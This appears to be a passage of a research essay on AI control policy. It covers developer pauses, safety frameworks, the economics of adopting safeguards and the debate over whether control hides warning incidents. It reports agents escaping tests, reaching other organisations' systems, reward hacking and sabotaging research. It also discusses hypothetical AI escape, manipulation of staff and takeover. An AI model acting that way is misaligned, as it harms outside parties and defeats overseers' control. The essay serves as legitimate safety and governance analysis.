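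The pauses also give a rough idea of how long a strong developer needs to build safeguards without help. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's new monitoring is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and that Anthropic said it had built a similar tool. Both companies put substantial new monitoring in place within weeks. Publication might therefore have saved either of them weeks rather than years, though Anthropic finished its own account after OpenAI had described its system and may have learned something from it. A developer with fewer engineers would save more time.

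### Whether a less cautious developer has paused

OpenAI and Anthropic are imperfect test cases for the worry about careless developers. Even if OpenAI is the less cautious of the two, its pauses may not show that distrust of its models restrains such a company. Its two large pauses followed breaches that exposed it to public criticism and obliged it to contact other organisations. By October it had told more than 100 of them about unauthorised activity by its agents. A developer might pause in those circumstances to protect its reputation, even if it still trusted its models.

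Meta and Google have not publicly described a comparable pause in training or internal use until new safeguards were ready, though either may have paused privately. According to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan article from Freedom Bunker, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Release dates are poor evidence about internal caution, since a company can pause one training run while it finishes products based on another. Anthropic, for example, released new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, in the month it had originally planned to begin pretraining their successor.

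A developer that never pauses could be confident in its safeguards, indifferent to the danger, or using models too weak to cause alarm. Safeguards have done much to keep its research going only in the first case. The record from 2026 therefore supports the premise about distrust in the case of developers that already have safety teams and public commitments, but it provides little evidence about the less cautious developers that the worry concerns most.

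### AI's share of the research

How much safeguards affect the pace of research depends first on how much AI contributes to it. Anthropic said that Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged into its systems in May 2026, and reports at the end of November still put the share above 80%. Anthropic also reported, based on ratings by its own models, that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude still worked under human supervision when it led.

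Shares like these don't directly measure how much faster research goes. If researchers used to spend a quarter of their time writing code and AI now saves them 80% of that, they save a fifth of their total time. Research then goes 25% faster, or less if they have to spend some of the saved time checking the code.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation got 3.1 eight-hour days of work from agents for every day of human labour. Before June, the agents' total was below the humans'. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at OpenAI's prices for outside customers. Yet more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and agents did very little high-level planning. OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than these measures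 because work that is harder to automate becomes the new bottleneck.

Estimates of how much AI speeds up overall progress have risen. Anthropic had earlier found that AI had not produced a sustained doubling of its pace. In November, METR reviewed the company's internal data, interviewed its staff, and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR's researchers attributed much of the increase to help from AI.

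This doesn't contradict the earlier finding, since METR looked at a particular kind of ability and didn't attribute the whole doubling to AI. If AI and everything else each multiplied the pace by the same amount, AI multiplied it by about 1.41. Returning to the previous year's level of AI help would then reduce Anthropic's pace by about 29%.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives AI less credit for progress at his own company. In a November essay, he attributed OpenAI's acceleration in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and to a lesser extent to automation. He thought AI might help discover improvements in pretraining as early as 2027, which would increase AI's share of the credit. Averaging the two judgements would mean little because they concern different companies and come from people with different access.

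### The acceleration at stake

Publishing control techniques can speed up AI research only to the extent that distrust of AI is slowing it down. Suppose a tenth of a developer's research time goes to work that AI could do five times faster, but the developer doesn't trust AI to do it. If a safeguard lets the developer use AI for this work, that work takes a fiftieth of the original total time instead of a tenth. The whole job then takes 92% as long as before, so research goes about 9% faster. The table shows the result for other shares and speeds.

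| Share of work held back | Done twice as fast | Done five times as fast | Done instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% faster overall | 4% | 5% |
| 10% | 5% | 9% | 11% |
| 25% | 14% | 25% | 33% |
| 50% | 33% | 67% | 100% |

The share of its work that a developer is holding back matters more than the speed of the model. If that share is a tenth, even an infinitely fast model can't speed up the whole by more than 11%. Nobody has published the share for any company, but OpenAI's heavy use of agents suggests that in normal weeks it is closer to the top of the table than the bottom.

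Safeguards can also slow research. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the AI work it monitors. If that made the newly permitted work take 20% longer, the 9% gain would fall to about 8%. The slowdown is greater if a developer also has to monitor work that its agents were already doing. If agents already handle half of the developer's working time and monitoring makes that half take 20% longer too, a developer that applied the safeguard everywhere would take 2% longer to do the whole job than before.

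Restrictions on one model may also slow research less than they appear to, because researchers find other uses for the computers. In the week after OpenAI tightened its rules for Astra in August, the computing power given to Astra-class models in the training work it analysed fell by 59.2%. Computing power for other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that Astra had accounted for about a quarter of the total beforehand and that the total fell by only about 2%. The starting point was unusual, because most of the Astra work in the preceding weeks was safeguard testing.

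The other models were presumably less useful for this work, or OpenAI would have been using them already. If an hour of computing on them was 80% as useful as an hour on Astra, the restriction reduced the value of this work by about 5%. If it was half as useful, the reduction was about 9%. A published safeguard that removed the restriction could have recovered no more than this loss.

The effect of Anthropic's 14-day wait can be estimated in a similar way. If a new frontier model arrives every four months and makes all research 20% faster than the previous one did, waiting two weeks to use it would reduce the research done in those four months by about 2%. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which on the same assumptions would reduce research by 8% to 12%.

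Small gains in research speed can matter when competitors are close. A developer that works 9% faster does twelve months of research in about eleven. Amodei describes American frontier companies as rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Gaining a month each year could therefore noticeably change a rival's position. If every 1% of extra speed eventually brought another 0.3% through better models, the 9% gain would grow to about 12%.

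But if the developer would have built its own safeguard two months later, a 9% gain over those two months is only about five days of research. A developer that instead stops all frontier training until it has a safeguard could save up to the full two months by copying one, which is more than ten times as much.

Published techniques are therefore likely to speed up research most by ending complete halts early, and those halts have been short. OpenAI's two-week and 11-day pauses totaled 25 days, about 7% of a year, and other work continued during both. Future halts could be longer. In a later assessment of its July incidents, Anthropic said that its pre-release testing had given no warning of misalignment this severe, and that monitoring becomes harder as models advance. If companies need months to build adequate safeguards for their next models, and are willing to wait that long, a published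 technique that works will save them much more time than it would have in 2026.

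## Who adopts published safety practice

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped work in 2026 until they had better safeguards. Other developers may ignore published safeguards, which some advocates of AI regulation consider the greater danger. They argue that applying safety research is optional unless the law requires it, and that careful companies slow down with each safeguard they adopt, so reckless companies that adopt none eventually take the lead. If they are right, strong safety research combined with weak regulation produces a more reckless leader than weak research would.

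The argument has four premises:

1. A developer with more capable AI improves its AI faster.
2. A developer with higher safety standards improves its AI more slowly.
3. A reckless developer is more likely to cause a catastrophe.
4. Without strong advocacy and policy work, careful developers adopt more new safeguards than reckless ones do.

Supporters expect small differences to grow, because investors favour whichever company is ahead and better models speed up work on their successors. They would move money from technical safety research to advocacy and policy if there were not enough for both.

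### Whether caution costs a developer its lead

More capable AI seems to speed up AI research. METR's researchers credited AI with much of Anthropic's faster progress in the year to November. But a lead need not keep growing, because rivals copy what the leader has done. How much a safeguard slows a developer also matters. If two developers are level and one adopts safeguards that slow it by 5%, it will be about 18 days behind after a year. A 20% slowdown would leave it about 73 days behind, which could decide a race between companies only a few months apart.

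The premise that caution slows a developer is probably the argument's weakest, as even its supporters concede. It has some basis, since tests use computing power, a failed test can force a company to retrain a model, and a careful company may turn down profitable work. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic forfeited a Pentagon contract because it would not allow unrestricted use of its model. Yet the same index gives Anthropic the highest safety grade of nine developers and describes its model as the strongest at the time. The causation may run the other way, since a leading company can afford more safety staff. Supporters can also reply that caution will slow Anthropic later, though it has not yet made the company lose its lead.

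Control fits this premise especially badly because it can make a careful developer faster. In the invented figures used earlier, a developer that won't use an untrusted model without safeguards produces 40 units of research a month before a control technique is available and 90 afterwards, if the model is harmless. A reckless rival that ignores the technique produces 100 throughout, so its lead shrinks from 60 units to 10. If the model is secretly ruining research, the careful developer goes from 40 units to 81 while the reckless one stays at 70, so uneven adoption puts the careful developer ahead. The argument works much better for long periods of testing, which take time and add little to the developer's output.

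Recklessness makes any given model more dangerous, but a careless company with weak models may still pose less risk than a careful one with the strongest models. Known incidents are not enough to determine which companies are more reckless. The most serious incidents of 2026 happened at OpenAI and Anthropic, which have the two highest safety grades. Both run very capable agents and disclose a lot about what goes wrong, so they would have more incidents to report even if they were the most careful companies. The premise is most likely to hold if, as the argument predicts, a reckless company has matched or overtaken the best models.

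### When each fear is justified

People who worry that publication speeds up less cautious developers expect those developers to adopt control techniques, while people who worry about uneven adoption expect them not to. Each group could be right about different techniques. A hurried developer has its own reasons to install a monitor that lets agents run unsupervised all night, since the monitor may pay for itself. The same developer will probably skip a rule that outsiders must test every model before staff can use it, because the rule delays the work.

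Publishing a control technique speeds up a less cautious developer if distrust was holding it back and the technique brings in work worth more than it costs. It puts careful developers at a disadvantage if the technique costs more than it brings in and nothing obliges their rivals to use it. Many techniques will bring in more than they cost at some companies and less at others.

Both fears can also come true at one company if it adopts just enough of a method to feel safe relaxing its limits. Counting that company either as an adopter or as one that ignored the research would then hide the problem.

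### What nine developers had published by mid-2026

Published commitments are a partial test of the premise that careful developers adopt more safeguards. For the July 2026 edition of its index, the Future of Life Institute gathered evidence up to 3 June and asked seven experts to grade nine developers. One of the index's 37 indicators is whether a company has installed or prepared systems to monitor and control its own models during internal deployment. Five of the companies also answered a questionnaire about their practices.

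| Developer | Overall grade and score | Public commitment on internal use | Own account of its safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | Will log all critical AI development work and have AI analyse the logs, once models reach a set level of research ability | Substantially implemented |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | Monitors all standard internal coding agents | Implementation in progress |
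| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | Will add safeguards if it judges the remaining risk from internal use unacceptable | Fully implemented |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | Will assess catastrophic risk from internal use and report to authorities as appropriate | Substantially implemented |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | None found | No framework published |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | None found | Did not answer |
| xAI | F (0.65) | None found | Did not answer |
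| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | None found | Did not answer |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | None found | Did not answer |

The four highest-ranked companies have all published some commitment on internal use, and the other five have published none. The four with commitments have also published the most safety research. The Future of Life Institute counted 46 publications relevant to extreme risks from Anthropic between 2023 and May 2026, 40 from Google DeepMind, 28 from OpenAI and nine from Meta. Alibaba had four and the remaining developers had none. These counts don't measure how much published research a company reads. Nationality doesn't explain the split, since the five without commitments include xAI, which is American, and Mistral, which is French, as well as the Chinese companies Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

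Even the leaders' commitments have large gaps. Anthropic lists its stricter controls, such as keeping parts of the company separate and preventing unauthorised changes to models, only as industry-wide recommendations. Meta does not tie its promised assessments directly to misalignment. The entry for Google DeepMind covers only its general safety framework and omits the much fuller control roadmap it published in June.

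Since the previous edition, Meta has risen from sixth to fourth place and xAI has fallen from fourth to seventh. Meta rose after it published a more detailed framework, which for the first time treats loss of control as a category of risk. The reviewers found no evidence that xAI has a meaningful safety team or a procedure connecting its danger thresholds to its deployment decisions. In its August 2025 risk framework, xAI does promise to shut a system down fully in an emergency. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that xAI relies heavily on numerical benchmarks, unlike most other companies. Numerical limits are easy to check, but they only constrain a developer if crossing them has consequences.

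DeepSeek, Mistral, Z.ai and Alibaba all release model weights that anyone can download, and DeepSeek has also released intermediate versions from training. This access helps outside researchers, but they cannot learn from it how closely the companies monitor their own agents. Each company still needs its own safeguards when it uses models for research.

### Chinese developers and smaller companies

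At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 20 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that eight of them had not done so, including all three Chinese signatories. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories without a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai. It adds that IBM had only summarised its existing practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI on its devices. These two companies probably account for the difference between the counts.

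Safety commitments vary among Chinese developers. DeepSeek joined other Chinese firms in an earlier set of written promises (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) but was absent from a second round, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* The state-backed Shanghai AI Lab worked with Concordia AI, an organisation that promotes AI safety in China, to publish a detailed framework for managing frontier risks. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, 13 Chinese companies have signed commitments on agent safety.

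Concordia AI also tests models itself. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* describes a platform that tracks 15 leading developers worldwide for risks from cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control. In May 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. This finding also covers companies outside China, and it concerns the models themselves rather than the monitoring around them, but it suggests that developers progress unevenly, both across different kinds of safety and relative to one another.

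DeepSeek's failing grade may also be out of date. An October briefing from Concordia AI covered DeepSeek's efforts against reward hacking by agents, which means scoring well without doing the task properly, and a new safety department at ByteDance. Neither development shows that the company has adopted control techniques, but a developer that publishes little about its safeguards could be doing more than a grade based on public documents suggests.

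Many smaller companies build agents on top of other developers' models. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 agents and found that half referred to an AI safety framework, while ten had no documentation of one. Only one of the five agents from companies incorporated in China had such a framework, though the index notes that the others may comply without saying so publicly.

### Written policies and working practice

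Written safety commitments have spread slowly, even though a company can copy a policy much more easily than a working safeguard. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted every leading practice in its peers' frameworks would have scored 54%.

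The gap was widest for governance, where a company that copied the best existing practices would score 75%, but the median was 20%. Appointing an executive responsible for risk or involving internal auditors doesn't require a scientific breakthrough, yet seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described something like a chief risk officer in detail. These practices were public and fairly well understood, so companies probably knew about them but saw too little benefit in binding themselves.

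Measures against loss of control were weak for a different reason. Stelling and colleagues found that companies mostly described research they hoped to do, without specifying the safeguards they would use. A published control technique could give these companies a specific safeguard to commit to. The scores record whether a commitment is present rather than how good it is, and they involve subjective judgement. A company's documents also may not match what it does.

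A company's internal monitoring can be weaker or stronger than its publications suggest. OpenAI had published the fullest account of its internal monitoring, but in July its agents escaped from a test that this monitoring did not cover. Z.ai has no public plan, yet it told the Future of Life Institute that it logs all internal use of its models, analyses every interaction for abnormal activity, and has live monitoring that can automatically replace suspicious outputs. Nobody outside the company appears to have checked this account, but if it is accurate, Z.ai does things that some higher-ranked companies only promise.

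Companies' policies also vary widely in how hard they are to meet. Google DeepMind described its framework as fully implemented, meaning that it had taken the measures required by the policy and by the risks it had detected. OpenAI described its own as still in progress. Google DeepMind's framework calls for extra monitoring only when the company judges the remaining risk unacceptable, so the company could meet it with little monitoring in place. A company that admits its work is unfinished might therefore be doing more than one that reports full implementation.

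OpenAI also told the Future of Life Institute that outside evaluators finished their safety tests after the model was already in broad internal use. So a company can test a model seriously before selling it and still expose its own research to the model before those tests are finished. The International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (2025), written by independent experts for governments, also warned that implementation of frontier safety frameworks can be mixed.

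To find out whether developers have adopted a technique in practice, an auditor would need to know their monitoring coverage, their response times, and how often alerts have led someone to stop a run. Developers could publish these figures without revealing how their monitors work. Until more of them do, comparing companies will mainly show which ones are willing to make public promises.

### What could move a reluctant developer

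Even a developer that cares little about safety has a financial reason to look for agents that fake results or corrupt training runs, because they waste its computing power. This may be why DeepSeek worked on reward hacking, a problem that led Anthropic to discard three days of training. Self-interest gives developers less reason to prevent damage to other people. A company might monitor its agents for wasted computing time and pay much less attention to whether they could break into someone else's systems.

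Customers can demand safeguards as a condition of buying. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found documented compliance standards, such as those for information security, for 25 of its 30 agents, but references to an AI safety framework for only 15. Much of the difference is probably because business customers commonly ask for security certificates. They have less reason to ask what a developer's models do in its own research department, because failures there may never affect the product they buy. If the industry's security questionnaires included questions about internal agents, a developer that wanted large clients would have to answer them.

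Cloud companies could apply similar pressure. After security worries about OpenClaw, an agent that became popular in China, a Chinese industry alliance focused on the cloud providers that host such agents. Concordia AI reports that the alliance collected good practices from these providers and ran security tests. A few providers can influence thousands of users this way, but they have less power over a frontier developer that owns its computers.

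Insurers may care more than customers, because they would have to pay for an accident. If a developer has $500 million of liability cover, and better monitoring would reduce the yearly chance of a full claim from 5% to 3%, the insurer's expected cost would fall by $10 million a year. The insurer could offer most of that as a discount, which would persuade the developer to install monitoring that costs $5 million but not monitoring that costs $50 million. Insurance covers only part of the danger, because the worst accidents would exceed any policy, and sabotage of a company's own safety research might harm nobody until years later.

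Lawsuits could make such cover more important. The Future of Life Institute describes a growing number of wrongful-death claims against OpenAI, Google and other companies over chatbots' conversations with users. These cases give companies a financial reason to fix problems the public can see. A claim over a badly supervised internal agent would require a victim outside the company who could trace the harm back to the agent.

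Staff can press for safeguards that customers would not notice, if the company employs people who know and care about them. Z.ai reported a safety centre with more than ten technical staff, who work mainly on immediate product safety. xAI gave its reviewers no sign of a comparable group. Employees also need to be able to object. The Future of Life Institute judged Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable but criticised the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. It also noted that China has no legal framework to protect whistleblowers. A published technique gives worried employees something specific to ask for, but this helps only if managers are willing to listen.

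### Legal duties and the White House accord

Laws can require safety practices from a company that doesn't respond to any of these pressures. The EU AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Stelling and colleagues explain that a developer can show compliance by signing the Act's Code of Practice, which requires it to give the European AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks that cover internal deployment.

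New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to publish safety protocols and to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. WXXI News (2026) reported that developers would have to register from November.

These laws appear to have had some effect. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Chinese rules have also produced practices that voluntary promises did not. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) commended Chinese companies for measures that domestic regulation requires or encourages, including content labels and incident reports. Z.ai later reported a written policy of notifying a regulator if a model proved unacceptably risky, while OpenAI said it had no such written requirement.

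Mistral's record is a reason not to expect too much from regulation. The company is based in Europe, the region with the most developed AI law, but it came last in the 2026 index and had not yet published a plan for monitoring internal use. European legal duties may still change its conduct, since the index only covered evidence up to June.

The laws also require documents more than they require particular safeguards. A company can largely write its own framework and then follow it. Under SB 53, a company that breaks its framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues say it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. At the revenue it reported for late November, OpenAI earns $1 million in about ten minutes. The fine might even encourage vague commitments, because a broken promise to review every serious alert within an hour is easier to prove than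 a broken promise to respond as appropriate.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 deals more directly with working practice. President Trump signed it with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press (2026) reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor with access to a company's records could check whether monitors are running and whether anyone reads the alerts, which published frameworks can't show. The accord includes xAI, the American developer with the weakest grade. But it is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company could withdraw if the controls became expensive. It doesn't include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai or Mistral.

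A rule that applied to all close competitors would remove much of the disadvantage described in the uneven-adoption argument, because a careful company would no longer be slowing down alone. If the rule required only a written framework, most of the disadvantage would remain, because careful companies would still pay for reviewers and computing power while others complied by producing a document.

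### How caution changes under competition

Anthropic's record suggests that a company's caution depends partly on what its rivals do, whereas the uneven-adoption argument treats companies as careful or reckless by nature. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause scaling its models, delay deploying them, or both, whenever its ability to scale exceeded its ability to follow its own safety procedures. It dropped that commitment in version 3.0, in February 2026, and promised to delay as needed only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

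Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk depends on several developers, and that applying strong safeguards regardless of what competitors do could be counterproductive. This is close to the uneven-adoption argument, but here a careful company uses it to justify being less strict. Critics can fairly answer that every company in a race could make the same argument. The policy has also kept changing, and METR's *Published company policies* lists four versions before 3.0 and four more after it.

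Other leading developers have weakened their promises too. Google DeepMind said in its first framework that it would pause development or deployment if its safeguards fell short. It said in the second that it might pause, and the current framework contains no such commitment. Meta used to call for stopping development at its highest danger level but now calls for continuing with mitigations. OpenAI still promises to halt development of a model that reaches its critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards, but it reserves the right to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had established a lasting alternative.

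Safety promises that depend on what rivals do can weaken across the whole industry, because each company that relaxes gives the others an excuse to do the same. Stelling and colleagues had warned of this two months before Anthropic changed its policy, because several frameworks already measured risk relative to competitors. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 risks from AI, including the wider problem of competitive dynamics. On average, the experts gave competitive dynamics a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carried on as they were, and no more than 10% if they took pragmatic measures against the risks.

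Anthropic's new condition also connects the two arguments about publication, because its promise to delay holds only while it has a significant lead. A rival could end that lead by using a published control technique to catch up, or by skipping burdensome safeguards. Either way, Anthropic would be less bound to be careful, whether or not it adopts the technique itself.

After weakening its promise in February 2026, Anthropic still paused training and evaluations several times that year, and in November it delayed pretraining its next model for six weeks. These decisions show that a company can retreat from a written commitment and still stop work when it sees a problem. They don't prove that Anthropic had become more cautious, since it may have paused more because its models had become more dangerous. In the summer, the Future of Life Institute had found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google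 DeepMind supported the option of pausing in principle, but only if competitors in several countries stopped too. None of the three had committed to going first, as Anthropic then did in November.

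## Whether wider control hides early warnings

A warning incident is a visible failure, short of catastrophe, that moves companies, governments or the public to act. Several of the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 followed failures that had reached other people's computers. If better control had stopped those failures, the companies might have paused less and governments would have had less to react to. Publishing control techniques could make warning incidents rarer without reducing the worst failures as much.

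### Kulveit's dam

In March 2025, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit argued in *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk* that control could hide early warnings, though he called this mostly a guess about how things will play out. He thinks control makes little difference if alignment is going reasonably well. If alignment is failing, he expects control mainly to replace moderately large incidents with either incidents too small to change anything or a full AI takeover.

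Kulveit argues that the world already resists takeover by any single agent in many ways. Overthrowing the Chinese government, for example, would be difficult. In most cases where control would stop a misaligned AI, he thinks the rest of society would have stopped it anyway, after it had done enough damage to frighten people into serious action. He points to aviation, where states acted effectively only after people had died, even when experts already knew about the dangers. An attack that control stops leaves much weaker evidence. Kulveit expects the AI company to say something vague, such as "our safety systems performed as designed", because a full account could threaten its survival.

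Kulveit compares control to a dam that holds back the floods expected every one, five or ten years but is too small for a 50-year flood. People feel safe and build houses by the river, so the large flood does more damage than it would have done without the dam. The extra building is risk compensation, and a developer could avoid the equivalent by keeping its old limits on its models. But the public would still see fewer small AI incidents, and so have less reason to prepare for a large one. He does not oppose all containment, and thinks methods based on formal proofs or theory have a better chance of working on stronger systems.

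### What anyone would see without control

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, replied that the concern was real but that he doubted it made control harmful overall, because looking for misbehaviour usually produces more evidence of it. He would be surprised if it were better to avoid looking, let AIs succeed at something large, and hope that the response outweighed the added danger.

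Greenblatt asked which incidents Kulveit had in mind. They would have to be preventable by control, alarming enough to provoke a strong response to misalignment, and unlikely enough to lead to catastrophe that they would be worth having. The clearest example he could think of was a weak AI that escapes and does enough obvious damage to alarm people, but has less than a 1% chance of succeeding. He thought this unlikely because he expects AIs to avoid killing people or causing other clear damage until they have a plausible chance of success.

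Most of the failures that worry Greenblatt would happen inside a company. A model might run unmonitored copies of itself, sabotage research or manipulate the staff. He sees no chance that outsiders would notice these failures, so only the company could catch them. He thinks an escape could provoke a much stronger response if people caught it late, but it might well go unnoticed too.

Anthropic's experience with Mythos Preview partly supports this reply. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Anthropic reviewed the model for 24 hours before wider internal use, and that the most concerning behaviour emerged only later, while staff were using it under monitoring.

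Kulveit answered that it matters whether the evidence reaches the public or only a company's safety team. He did not expect a company to shut down after catching its new model sabotaging its work. He also thinks that seizing power unnoticed is much harder than seizing it openly, so even quite smart AIs would make mistakes that people could see. With control in place, he expects sneakier attempts from more intelligent systems. His example of a useful early scare was Sydney, the erratic persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which unsettled users in 2023. Greenblatt doubted that Sydney had done much to motivate a response.

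The two also expect different kinds of incidents. Kulveit expects a smooth range from small accidents to catastrophe, with control removing the smaller ones. Greenblatt expects few public accidents, especially fatal ones, until it is too late, perhaps because he also expects faster progress. Another participant thought society would respond only after mass job losses, when the outcome would already be settled. If Greenblatt or this participant is right, control would hide few useful warnings.

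The effect of control on overall risk depends partly on whether developers report what they catch, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that without control there is a 30% chance of a warning incident before anyone builds a model capable of catastrophe, and that the response to it would cut the later risk of catastrophe from 20% to 10%. The overall risk is then 17%. If control removes every warning incident and prevents no catastrophes, the risk rises to 20%. But if developers using control have a 60% chance of catching a serious attempt, and a public report of it lowers the later risk to 15%, the overall risk is 17% again, before counting any catastrophe that control prevents directly. If developers keep their catches secret, control has to prevent 15% of catastrophes to bring the risk back down to 17%.

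### Letting people come to harm

One critic of Kulveit's post wrote that it seems "naïvely evil" to knowingly let the world walk into a medium-sized catastrophe. The critic accepted that preventing a smaller harm might sometimes be wrong if it made extinction more likely. But people who withhold help because they expect others to make mistakes can easily deceive themselves.

Kulveit replied that he was not advocating that anyone deliberately create warning incidents, but the critic had objected to failing to prevent them. In the critic's version of the dam analogy, several houses already stand by the river and a flood is coming, and someone who could protect them decides not to because more people might build there later.

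Greenblatt also tested the argument by asking whether Kulveit favoured letting anyone download the weights of an AGI. If visible trouble is valuable, releasing such a system should look better than having it escape. Greenblatt thought a person could hold that view coherently, but he expected such a release to kill a great many people. He also expected it to make slowing AI development much harder, because anyone could use the system to automate AI research.

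A warning may not require damage. In an exchange published by Forethought, a research organisation, someone asked whether making AIs less inclined to rebel would remove the chance of a warning. The reply was that an AI could be paid to provide compelling evidence of misalignment, which would have a similar effect without the harm. But a company could pay for the evidence and keep it to itself, so the problem Kulveit raised would remain.

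### When working control looks like proof of safety

Control can mislead the developer as well as the public. In *The Case Against AI Control Research*, Wentworth expects most of the danger to come from later systems and flawed research rather than early scheming. He argues that a central path to disaster is for early AI to make people think they can handle stronger AI. A developer that correctly concludes its model is not scheming may trust the model's plan for aligning its successor too readily.

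Success in other fields could make the mistake more tempting. Wentworth expects the same AIs to make checkable breakthroughs, for instance in physics, but to produce poor work on alignment. Where answers are hard to check, evaluators have predictable biases, and a model trained on their judgements can learn to satisfy those biases instead of answering correctly.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its model is scheming and a 60% chance that its plan for aligning the next model is flawed. Its monitor has an 80% chance of catching a scheming model within a year and never raises a false alarm. After a year without alarms, the developer can lower its estimate of scheming to about 5%. But if the flaws in the plan have nothing to do with scheming, their probability is still 60%, so the developer would be wrong to treat the quiet year as proof of safety.

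Some people in the discussion thought control could still help with Wentworth's problem. One argued that flawed research would be harder to deal with if the models producing it were also scheming. Another hoped that AIs less powerful than superintelligence would produce convincing evidence that racing is dangerous. This person thought control might help a little by allowing more experiments at the right time, and that people could more easily act cautiously if no escaped AI was attacking them. A third person replied that an openly hostile AI, if weak enough to bargain with, might inspire more caution than a world in which control worked well and nobody had a convincing demonstration of the danger, especially if control made people overconfident.

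A year without incidents can create overconfidence, which is most useful to a less cautious developer. The developer can cite that record when employees or regulators ask it to slow down.

### Reporting, silence and partial adoption

Whether the spread of control hides warnings depends partly on what adopters do with the misbehaviour they catch.

A developer that uses control techniques and reports what they catch prevents some harm and still gives others evidence. But Hoefer (2026) notes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a report on what failed and what engineers knew at the time could be as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. A careless developer would take on this risk while its rivals and the public received much of the benefit.

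The US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA now ask for such reports. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) includes notifying the government and sharing information publicly among its ten voluntary practices. The guidance covers significant actions that an agent takes without instruction and that compromise its operator's controls. According to Hoefer, these count as incidents even if they affect nobody outside the company. The guidance also covers near-misses, which National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes as events that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident. Many of the attempts that control stops would presumably count as incidents or near-misses.

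A developer that adopts control and stays silent fits Kulveit's argument much better. It can still repair its models using what it learns from the attempts it catches, but nobody else can learn from them. American law mostly permits this silence. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, explain that a company may have no clear duty to disclose alarming behaviour found in testing unless it involves a data breach, an effect on investors, harm to consumers or an industry-specific trigger. Good control makes those consequences less likely, so a company with better safeguards may have to report less. New York's RAISE Act could narrow this gap in disclosure from January if an attempt that the developer stopped counts as a safety incident.

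A developer that adopts only the visible parts of AI control might cut its agents off from the internet and publish a policy, but hire nobody to review what the agents do inside the company. It would prevent many of the failures that outsiders could notice, but learn little about sabotage of its own research. The more dangerous failures would then continue without warning to the developer or the public. Safeguards that partly work can therefore hide more than safeguards that don't work at all, since outsiders will keep noticing failures if nothing prevents them.

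Wide adoption of control makes warning incidents less likely and also affects where they come from. Suppose five developers each have an independent 10% chance of causing a warning incident in a given year, so the chance of at least one is 41%. If control cuts each developer's chance to 2%, the overall chance falls to about 17% when four adopt it and to about 10% when all five do. If the one developer without control is behind the others, the warning probably comes from a weaker model, which Kulveit would prefer. If that developer is the leader, the first visible failure may involve the world's most capable model.

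### The response to the summer of 2026

The incidents of summer 2026 prompted a sharper version of the argument, which is that if models keep improving and nobody solves alignment soon, disasters are inevitable, and early ones will do less damage because weaker models will cause them. Better containment and delayed releases reduce the danger for now, but they leave powerful, misaligned models working on AI research inside companies, where the public can't see them. On this view, releasing such a model would be better than keeping it under control to do that work. Someone who accepts this view may still think it immoral to lower control standards, and so ask companies for more openness instead. The view also depends on the assumption that an alarmed public would make the outcome better.

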